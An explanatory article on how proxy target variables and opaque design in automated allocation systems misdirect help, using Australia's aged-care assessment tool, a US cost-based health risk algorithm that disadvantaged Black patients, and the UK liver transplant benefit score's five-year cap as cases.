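# Proxy objectives and opaque decisions in automated resource allocation

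## How an automated system turns an aim into allocations

Automated resource allocation is the use of software to decide, or to help officials decide, who gets something scarce, such as a place in a hospital programme, a subsidised home, a cash benefit or a donor organ. Agencies also use these methods to direct scrutiny, for instance to choose which welfare claims to investigate. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), such systems now inform life-altering decisions about millions of people in healthcare, education, criminal justice, employment and finance.

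Need, hardship and vulnerability do not appear in any database, so designers of most of these systems use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. A poor proxy can send help to the wrong people even when everyone involved means well and the software runs as written. Opacity makes this worse because applicants, staff and overseers who cannot find out how a decision was made may not notice that anything is wrong.

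### The parts of a system

An allocation system has seven parts: an aim, a stated objective, a target variable, input data, a score, a cutoff and an action. Different people choose them, often years apart. All seven are at least partly public for Australia's Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people in their own homes.

The aim is what the people responsible want the allocation to achieve. In Australian aged care, the aim came out of politics and is, roughly, that older people get the help they need. In February 2021, a royal commission on aged care recommended a new care programme and a single assessment process. The government built the Integrated Assessment Tool, which combines a questionnaire and an algorithm, to do the assessing.

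The aim is too loose to program, so somebody writes down a narrower version, the stated objective. Talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) give it as allocating funding "consistently to older people based on their clinical needs". This wording already contains a choice of values. Clinical need, read strictly, doesn't take into account whether the applicant has a daughter living next door, whereas an objective based on hardship would. Liu and colleagues discuss at length another possible objective, which ranks people by how much the help would improve their outcome rather than by how badly off they are without it, and this can favour different people.

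The target variable is the recorded quantity that the software predicts or computes. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank that wants creditworthy customers might predict the probability of a missed payment. For the Australian tool, experts scored how much support a person would need given the answers to the assessment questions, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The tool therefore approximates expert opinion about support. That seems reasonable, although Open Forum adds that no studies show how well these combined assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

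Data scientists often choose the prediction target under constraints that have little to do with the aim. In measurement theory, the analyst first defines a concept and then collects data to fit it. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education and found that they instead started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it was workable. They weighed validity (whether the target measures what it should) against predictive performance, simplicity, resource requirements and how easily the definition would transfer to another institution. One interviewee set out to predict the complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict from the available measurements, and switched to kidney function. The project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee said that a clinical deployment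 would call for more caution.

Several of the interviewees had firm standards for accuracy. One would proceed only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their standards for validity were more flexible and depended on how high they thought the stakes were. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show how deciding what counts as ill health can become a matter of choosing the data column that predicts well.

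The choice of target variable affects the people subject to the decisions. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that an employer may have two target variables that serve the business equally well, one of which excludes more people from a protected group. When an agency has several goals, a single target leaves some of them out. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, explain that child welfare staff worry about both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and that a model that predicts only one can look better in testing than it performs in use.

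Input data are the recorded facts about each applicant. Australian assessors complete a long questionnaire and use eleven clinically validated instruments as needed. Most organisations have less to choose from, because they hold only what they collected to run their own operations. Liu and colleagues note that much healthcare data exists to support insurance billing, which helps explain why a widely used US algorithm for selecting patients for extra care predicted their costs. Earlier decisions also leave gaps in the records. For example, a lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved.

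The software uses these inputs to compute a score for each person, and the organisation treats people differently depending on whether their score is above or below a cutoff. In the simplest design, it serves a person with recorded characteristics *x* if *R(x) ≥ t*, where *R(x)* is the score and *t* the cutoff. Liu and colleagues describe two ways of choosing *t*. An organisation can start from the number of people it can serve and lower *t* until all the places are filled. Or it can weigh the two kinds of error, judging how much worse it is to miss someone in need than to serve someone who would have managed without help. When capacity determines *t*, whoever sets the budget also sets the cutoff, possibly without ever seeing a score.

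Agencies often sort people into categories before they ration. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, formalise two ways of doing it. Suppose there are 100 places and three categories, in order of priority, of 60, 80 and 200 people. Under hierarchical prioritisation the agency works down the list. All 60 people in the top category get a place. That leaves 40 places for the 80 people in the next one, which Moon and Guha call the cutoff category, and if everyone in it has an equal chance, that chance is 40/80, or one half. The remaining 200 people get nothing. In general, a person in the cutoff category has a chance of

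(*B* − *n*ₐ) / *n*

where *B* is the number of places, *n*ₐ the number of people in higher categories and *n* the size of the cutoff category itself.

Under weighted prioritisation, policymakers give each category a share of the places. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the same people, scores and budget as before, the chances become 50/60 (83 per cent), 30/80 (38 per cent) and 20/200 (10 per cent). Whether the 200 should have any chance at all is for policymakers to decide, and more statistical work on the scores would not settle it.

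The last part is the action the organisation takes for people on each side of a cutoff. Support at Home has eight classifications for ongoing care, each with its own quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). Under guidance that took effect on 1 November 2025, assessors were not to use the override function to move someone from one ongoing level to another, such as from 3 to 4, so for those levels the algorithm's output is in effect the funding decision. Elsewhere, the same score can lead to different actions. US courts use predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date to inform decisions about detention before trial and to recommend supervised release, which means counselling in some places and an electronic tag in others.

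### Four ways of making the score

Hand-written rules are conditions that people draft and programmers put into code. For example, an applicant might qualify if they are over a certain age and have an income below a certain figure. Code must be more precise than written policy often is, so programmers may end up making policy themselves, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

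A statistical formula takes its weights from past cases. An analyst uses regression to find the weights that best fit those cases. The resulting score might be three points for each hospital stay plus two for each chronic illness, which a clerk could calculate by hand.

Machine-learned models also draw on past cases, but they may combine hundreds of variables through thousands of branching steps. When they do, even their developers cannot state the rule in a sentence. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish models that replicate human judgements, such as essay grades, from models that predict an outcome, such as loan repayment. A model that replicates past judgements tends to copy their mistakes.

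A language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes in text such as case notes, along with a written instruction, and produces a score or a written recommendation. An instruction like "rank these applicants by need" replaces the target variable that someone would otherwise choose from a database. Testing is then needed to find out what the output actually tracks.

A real system can fit more than one of these kinds. In *Aged care single assessment system*, the Australian National Audit Office describes the aged-care tool as a "rules-based algorithm", but the Department built it on data from 22,002 trial assessments.

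Many of the systems that did serious harm were simple. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on data from faulty accounting software. Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the recovery of welfare debts using little more than arithmetic on income records. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* calls the results devastating. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many North American cities used to decide who got housing support first, takes a caseworker and a client about an hour to complete together. After evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, its developer announced that cities should phase it out. Simple methods can also be opaque. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, described the rules-based aged-care tool as a "technological black box", as EconoTimes reported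 in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### Five applicants and two places

To isolate the effect of the target variable, suppose five people apply for two places in a care programme that aims to serve the neediest. The programme cannot observe need, so it ranks applicants by what their care cost last year.

| Applicant | Need | Past spending | Rank by need | Rank by spending |
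|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Ranking by need would serve A and B. Ranking by spending serves B and C, and A, the neediest of the five, gets nothing. This is a target mismatch, a gap between the target variable and the aim it stands for. (Coston and colleagues call it target misalignment.)

Spending is a plausible proxy for need here. It puts the needier person ahead in six of the ten possible pairs of applicants, and among B, C, D and E its correlation with need is about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. Including A lowers the correlation to about 0.1. A very ill person can cost little to treat, perhaps because she lives far from a clinic. A designer who had checked the proxy only on people like the other four would have been fairly reassured.

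Better prediction would not help A, since the spending figures in the table are already exact. Extra capacity would help A only if there were four places, because the third goes to E, the least needy of the five. A check on totals would cause little concern, because B and C have a combined need of 14, which is 82 per cent of the 17 the programme could have reached by choosing A and B.

### Bad objective, bug, bad data or budget cut

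A's exclusion is an unintended consequence of the objective. The code and data are correct, so the remedy is to change what the system ranks by.

A software bug is a departure from what the designers specified. If a programmer sorts the spending list in the wrong direction, for example, the places go to D and A, the two lowest spenders, and A gets help by luck. Testers can catch this by comparing the code with the specification, a check that the original system would have passed.

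Bad input data can be harder to tell apart from a bad objective. Suppose the programme does measure need, but a clerk types 5 for A instead of 9. Ranking by need now serves B and C, just as ranking by spending did, and A gets the same refusal letter. Correcting her record would get her a place only if the data were the problem. If she cannot find out how the system works, she cannot tell whether to ask for a correction or for a change in how applicants are ranked.

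Data can also mislead even when it is entered correctly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor filling in a form to determine whether a person qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The answer was true but misrepresented how much help the person needed.

Officials can also present a deliberate cut as a technical change. Suppose the programme measures need correctly and uses a cutoff of 8, which admits A and B. The ministry decides to pay for only one place, raises the cutoff to 9 and announces a recalibration. B is excluded because the ministry wanted to save money. Liu and colleagues warn that predictive systems can lend legitimacy to austerity and cost-cutting in this way. Intent is hard to establish from outside. Passi and Barocas make a similar point about employers, who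 could pick a target variable because it stands in for race or gender. The discrimination would be hard to prove if the variable looked neutral.

Real cases mix these causes, and in Support at Home they are hard to separate. Open Forum argues that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and that the error rates of the eleven instruments compound when the tool combines them. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data for the Department, found that assessors had carried out very few of the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the Department reminded them. Taylor Fry also assessed the data mainly for a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions, before the Department had finished mapping recommended services to funding. The Department intended to use the same data for budget costings, and it has said that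 aged-care funding is limited. An older person who gets less than an expert would have given her may therefore have been affected by a poor target, sparse data, a spending limit, or a combination of these.

This does not prove that the tool's results are wrong. The Department says that more than 200,000 further assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the Department had administered the tool unreasonably, but EconoTimes reported that the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were incorrect. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

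## Predicting cost when the aim is health

Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. The programmes give patients access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. They are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients likely to gain most from them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that one widely used product ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. The software left out Black patients who were sicker than white patients it selected, although it did not use race as an input.

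The study is now the standard example of a target mismatch. It is unusually complete because the researchers had the software's inputs, scores and target variable, as well as records of the patients' later health.

### Construct validity and prediction error

In measurement theory, a construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or the need for care. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is named for. Coston and colleagues apply this idea to algorithms, and call an algorithm valid when it predicts the quantity its users think it predicts. A target mismatch means that the target variable lacks construct validity.

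This is different from predicting badly. Suppose a patient's need *N*, later cost *C* and score *R* are all on the same scale. The score's error as a guide to need is then

*N* − *R* = (*N* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first term is the mismatch, which stays the same however good the model gets, as in the five-applicant example. The second term is prediction error, the gap between the patient's actual cost and the cost the software predicted, which a better model or more data can reduce.

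Unrepresentative data is a separate problem from the mismatch between cost and health. A model trained mostly on city patients may predict costs badly for rural ones, and adding rural records should help. But if some patients cost little because they cannot get to a clinic, adding more records like theirs would not fix the mismatch. It would only reinforce the model's prediction that such patients will cost little.

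### Sicker patients at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues studied all primary-care patients on certain insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Seventy-one per cent of the patients had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

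Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score, so the score did not mean the same thing for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, differences of that size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent, respectively. These measurements are useful because the count of conditions depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them, so it would understate the gap if Black patients had more undiagnosed illness.

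The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected places in the programme. They took the white patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

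That figure shows how large the disparity was, but it does not predict what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, and it never swapped in a sick white patient from below the cutoff.

The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

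Obermeyer and colleagues give two explanations from earlier research for why less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, though they did not measure the causes themselves. Poorer patients find it harder to use care, even when insured, because of distance, transport, work or childcare. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or distrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, those with Black doctors were more likely to take up recommended preventive care.

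### Why checks on cost found nothing wrong

A common test for bias is whether the same score predicts the same outcome in each group. Developers would naturally run this test on the outcome the software predicts, which here was cost, and the software passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

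Black patients received too few places for how sick they were, and a headcount would not have shown this either. They were over-represented above the automatic cutoff, making up 17.7 per cent of patients there and 11.9 per cent of the sample, but they had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, against 1.2 for white patients.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would have accepted cost as a target. This is probably true if the evaluation stops at the overall correlation, since sicker people do cost more on average. But comparing illness between groups at the same score also tests construct validity, and it requires only health records linked to scores.

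Industry habits made such a check less likely. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Guerdan and colleagues describe a related habit they call "piggybacking", in which data scientists adopt a target because earlier projects used it. One of their interviewees proposed, for this reason, to predict whether university applicants would get a grade average above 3.0, but worried that the choice might carry over validity problems.

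Predicting cost more accurately can make the selection of patients worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why with an example from policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime.

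They also prove a general condition. Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as need, and let *Ŷ* be a prediction of the proxy that uses inputs *X* and some extra inputs *Z*. If *e* is the mean squared error in predicting *Y*, then

*e*(*X*, *Z*) − *e*(*X*) ≥ −2 E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

The covariance on the right is negative when, among people with the same *X*, those with higher predictions tend to have lower values of the true outcome. The right-hand side is then positive, and the model with more inputs does worse on the outcome people care about.

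Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They compared two models that predicted cost, one using 150 inputs and the other using 128, without past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

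### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the target they predicted. None used race as an input. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

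| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, where it reaches 26.7 per cent. That figure is a more realistic estimate than the simulated 46.5 per cent of what a hospital could achieve by retraining its software.

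Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is well within chance. Selecting those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9 per cent.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the software's maker. The paper did not name the company, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The company repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

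The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index combining cost and health. The health part was a prediction of active chronic conditions, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

This is good evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, because little else changed. But the 84 per cent figure refers to scores in the company's data, and the paper does not report how many more Black patients later got places or whether their health improved. The new target may also keep some of the old problem, since it still includes cost and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded conditions.

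The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive and asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it (*New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, Becker's Hospital Review). In 2020 Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells competing risk models, tested its own products for the same bias. By 2022 guidance for developers also covered the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and treats this separately from bias in the model.

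Much less is publicly known about what the products now predict. Obermeyer and colleagues described the new index as a first step and hoped to build improvements into a future version. Because most such software is proprietary, a patient or outside researcher usually cannot tell whether a given hospital's version still ranks people by cost.

### Was cost the wrong objective?

In a statement quoted in the news report *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do."

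Insurers need to forecast costs to set premiums and budgets, and a model that predicts illness would do this less well. Cost is also easy to use, because almost every claims database records it and the data need little cleaning. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that choosing cost was reasonable in some respects, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most.

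The hospital, however, used the score to choose patients for its programme. The software's stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs, and the hospital offered the programme as help for them. A model that is legitimate for pricing can still be a poor way to choose patients. One company may use algorithms for both purposes. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an insurer reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to actuarial work and marketing.

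Total cost is a doubtful target even for an insurer that cares only about money. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and home help. The relevant quantity is therefore avoidable cost. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5 per cent of it, against 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total cost, and its top group contained 50 per cent more Black patients. An insurer could have targeted savings better while also reducing the disparity.

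Reducing avoidable costs can still conflict with helping the sickest patients, because the patients whose crises are most expensive are not always the sickest. An insurer could resolve this by announcing that the programme exists to control costs and selecting patients on that basis. The selection would then match the stated aim, but the disparity would remain, and a regulator might still object. In its letter, New York said that state law bars insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm. The original design also assumed that the programme helps the sickest patients most, which is a question of predicting benefit rather than risk.

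### Testing a target before deployment

The most direct test is to measure health need itself for some patients. Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are merely expensive to measure. Health need mostly belongs to the second group, because nurses could assess patients in detail. Assessing everyone would defeat the purpose of the software, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model can still be enough to compare models. A hospital could assess a few hundred people across the range of scores and look for groups who are sicker than their scores suggest.

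Without such a sample, developers can compare several proxies. Liu and colleagues count it as evidence of validity when a conclusion holds across more than one proxy. In the hospital data, however, predictions of cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions were highly correlated but produced very different top groups. The proxies need to agree on which patients get a place, including within each patient group, and a high overall correlation does not establish that.

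Developers can also check whether an algorithm is predicting something it should not. Psychologists expect a depression questionnaire to track depression better than it tracks anxiety, and they call this property discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test of this property for algorithms.

The analyst names one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the aim, and an impermissible one. Using held-out data, she converts the algorithm's score into a separate probability for each outcome. For each person, she then measures the error in each probability and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted. With three permissible proxies, the impermissible proxy's rank would average 2.5 if the algorithm predicted all four outcomes equally well. To test whether a higher average could be due to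 chance, she repeatedly shuffles the four errors within each person and recalculates the average.

An algorithm passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the permissible outcomes better. A failure is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small.

Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 per cent of students, but not for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent. A version trained to remove information about race did not pass either.

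The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks. In this dataset 93 per cent of students are white, so a score made of random numbers, once converted into a probability, would give everyone about a 93 per cent chance of being white. On the measure Coston uses, the error would be only 0.07 for each white student, compared with 0.69 for a coin-flip guess about whether someone's grades are above the median. Race would therefore tend to be the best-predicted outcome even if the score contained no information about it. A measure that does not depend on how common an outcome is gives firmer grounds for concern. On the standard scale, where guessing scores 0.5, the original model scored 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. Anyone using the test would do well to choose outcomes that are about equally common, or to check the result with this second measure.

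The test also depends on naming the right impermissible proxy. Race would have been a poor choice for the care-management software because the average score was at the 50th percentile for white patients and the 52nd for Black patients, so the scores carried little information about race. The useful comparison would have been between high spending and serious illness, but someone would have had to suspect spending first. Passing the test also doesn't show that the permissible proxies are sound. Coston notes that a model could predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

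Often several targets are defensible and none is clearly best. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes choosing between them early with AEquity, a measure that compares how learnable the data are for different groups. The study applied AEquity to total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and reports that records from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased target.

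Developers can also combine targets. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) rank patients by a weighted average of the predictions for each target. Using the released hospital data, they searched for the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3 per cent. Those weights were 5 per cent on total cost, 95 per cent on chronic conditions and zero on avoidable cost. The resulting target was based almost entirely on illness, although the search was designed to maximise one group's share rather than to find the sickest people. The combined model still captured costs reasonably well.

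Using the same method, Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculated that switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target could change 1 to 2 per cent of selection decisions, whereas changing the weights on the three targets could change nearly 5 per cent. Developers who spend much more time refining a model than choosing its target may therefore be putting their effort in the wrong place.

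When the programme had room for 10 per cent of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every combination of weights. A hospital could offer these patients places straight away and use its nurses' time to assess the people whose selection depends on the weights.

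## Measuring benefit over five years only: the UK liver transplant score

The US care-management software ranked patients by cost when the aim was health. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score has a target much closer to its aim, because it estimates how much longer a patient would live with a donated liver than without a transplant. But it counts only the next five years, so for a patient of 30 it probably leaves out most of the benefit. This kind of target mismatch is a truncated horizon. Counting outcomes only up to a fixed date puts people whose benefit comes late at a disadvantage.

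NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, developed the score itself and introduced it in March 2018. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues criticise the score at length but accept that its developers took great care and were trying to save lives.

### How the score ranks patients

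Before 2018, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a donated liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The new scheme ranks patients nationally. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) says the working group had to choose the method with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the organisation's public description, also mentions increasing the life-years gained from transplanted livers.

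The score covers most adults who are waiting for a planned transplant because of chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores each eligible patient for that particular liver, so a patient's score varies with the donor. The original version used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*. The patient facts included age, sex, type of liver disease, blood results and number of tumours. The donor facts included age, cause of death, body mass index and diabetes.

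These facts go into two statistical models, each of which produces a survival curve. The first curve, *W*(*t*), gives the chance that the patient would still be alive after *t* days on the waiting list without a transplant. Statisticians estimated it from 4,519 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. The second, *T*(*t*), gives the chance of being alive *t* days after receiving the liver on offer, and came from 2,925 past transplants. The area under a survival curve up to a given day is the average number of days a patient would live up to that day. The score is the area between the two curves over five years, or 1,826 days:

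Score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ [*T*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

A patient who would live for an average of 400 days of the five-year period without a transplant and 1,600 with this liver scores 1,200. The highest scorer gets the offer. If her hospital declines it, the offer goes to the next patient.

Many livers never reach this stage. Emergency cases and several other groups come first, and a random draw sends 10 per cent of the remaining livers to a separate list for rarer conditions, where patients are ranked by waiting time. The score applies only to livers from donors who died from loss of brain function. If the donor died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to a regional centre, which chooses the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. Excluding the first wave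 of Covid-19, about 2,400 of them came from offers the score had directed to a named patient. A low score is therefore a serious disadvantage, but some patients with low scores still get a liver by another route.

### Why five years

The developers chose five years because of the data they had. Narayanan and colleagues quote their explanation that five-year data "were readily available ... while longer follow-up was not." Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues showed that data scientists often adjust a target to fit the available records, and here the adjustment affected who would get a liver.

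A patient group objected through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients, that a young adult who dies loses more expected years of life, and that a long wait is particularly damaging to people starting careers and families. NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group approved the method in principle, with the cap, in May 2015.

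The group's objection can be put in the same terms as the score. A patient's total gain from a transplant is

Total gain = Score + ∫₁₈₂₆^∞ [*T*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

The second term is the mismatch, which is small for a patient likely to die of something else within a few years of the cutoff and large for one who could live for decades.

Before adopting the method, the developers simulated a year of allocation under four ways of choosing who gets each liver, using 629 donors and 1,287 people who joined the waiting list in 2013. This test appears to have had the same five-year limit as the score.

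| Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regional arrangements | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit performed best in the simulation. But 5,262 patient-years among 1,287 people averages 4.1 years each, which only makes sense if the simulation also stopped counting at about five years. A liver that gave a young adult forty more years would have counted no more than one that gave an older patient five.

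The table also shows that the second survival curve contributed little. Ranking by need alone prevented just as many deaths as the full score and achieved 89 per cent of its gain in patient-years over the existing arrangements. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so almost everyone's predicted survival with a new liver is close to the five-year maximum. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although accounting for survival afterwards was supposed to be its main advantage.

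### What the cap does to younger patients

Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, filling in some details with synthetic data. They compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over. The two groups had very different Transplant Benefit Scores, although they were equally ill on three standard measures of severity. On UKELD, the measure the UK used before 2018, both had a median of 56.

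The first four rows of the table use the medians from that study. The last three use invented lifespans to illustrate what happens without the cap.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant, capped | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Predicted survival without one, capped | 861 days | 263 days |
| Difference | 712 days | 1,336 days |
| Reported median score | 706 | 1,317 |
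| *Illustration:* lifetime survival with a transplant | 25 years | 12 years |
| *Illustration:* lifetime survival without one | 3 years | 0.7 years |
| *Illustration:* difference | 22 years | 11.3 years |

The differences in the third row only approximate the reported scores, because subtracting one median from another is not the same as taking the median of each patient's difference. Older patients score nearly twice as high as younger ones. Of the 624-day gap between the groups, 598 days come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from predicted survival with one.

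Without the cap, the order reverses. This does not depend much on the invented figures. If younger patients would live three years without a transplant and older patients 0.7 years, the younger group gains more whenever its members live more than 2.3 years longer after a transplant than members of the older group. That is very likely for people in their thirties and forties.

According to the Edinburgh model, some patients aged 60 or over could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to score that high. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The modelling supports the slightly weaker claim that many younger patients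 had to become extremely ill before they could.

There is a reasonable argument for letting younger patients wait. If a patient of 35 can expect to survive for more than two years without a transplant and a patient of 65 for less than nine months, giving today's liver to the older patient and a later one to the younger might save both. The younger patient's loss from waiting should then be measured by comparing a transplant now with one next year, which makes it much smaller than 22 years.

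This works only if the later liver arrives. New patients keep joining the list, and many of them are older and score higher. The prediction that younger patients can safely wait is also uncertain, because people who receive a transplant drop out of the waiting-list data and nobody observes how long they would have lived without it. Waiting also harms patients who survive it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes an account from someone who waited more than three years for a transplant at 39 and became too ill to work by the second year. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide while on the list. The score does not include quality of life, so these harms do not affect a patient's place in the queue.

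### How having cancer improved predicted survival

The score's second fault affected people with liver cancer. If two patients were otherwise the same, the model could predict that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This lowered the cancer patient's estimated benefit. Narayanan and colleagues report that, in the scheme's first three years, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

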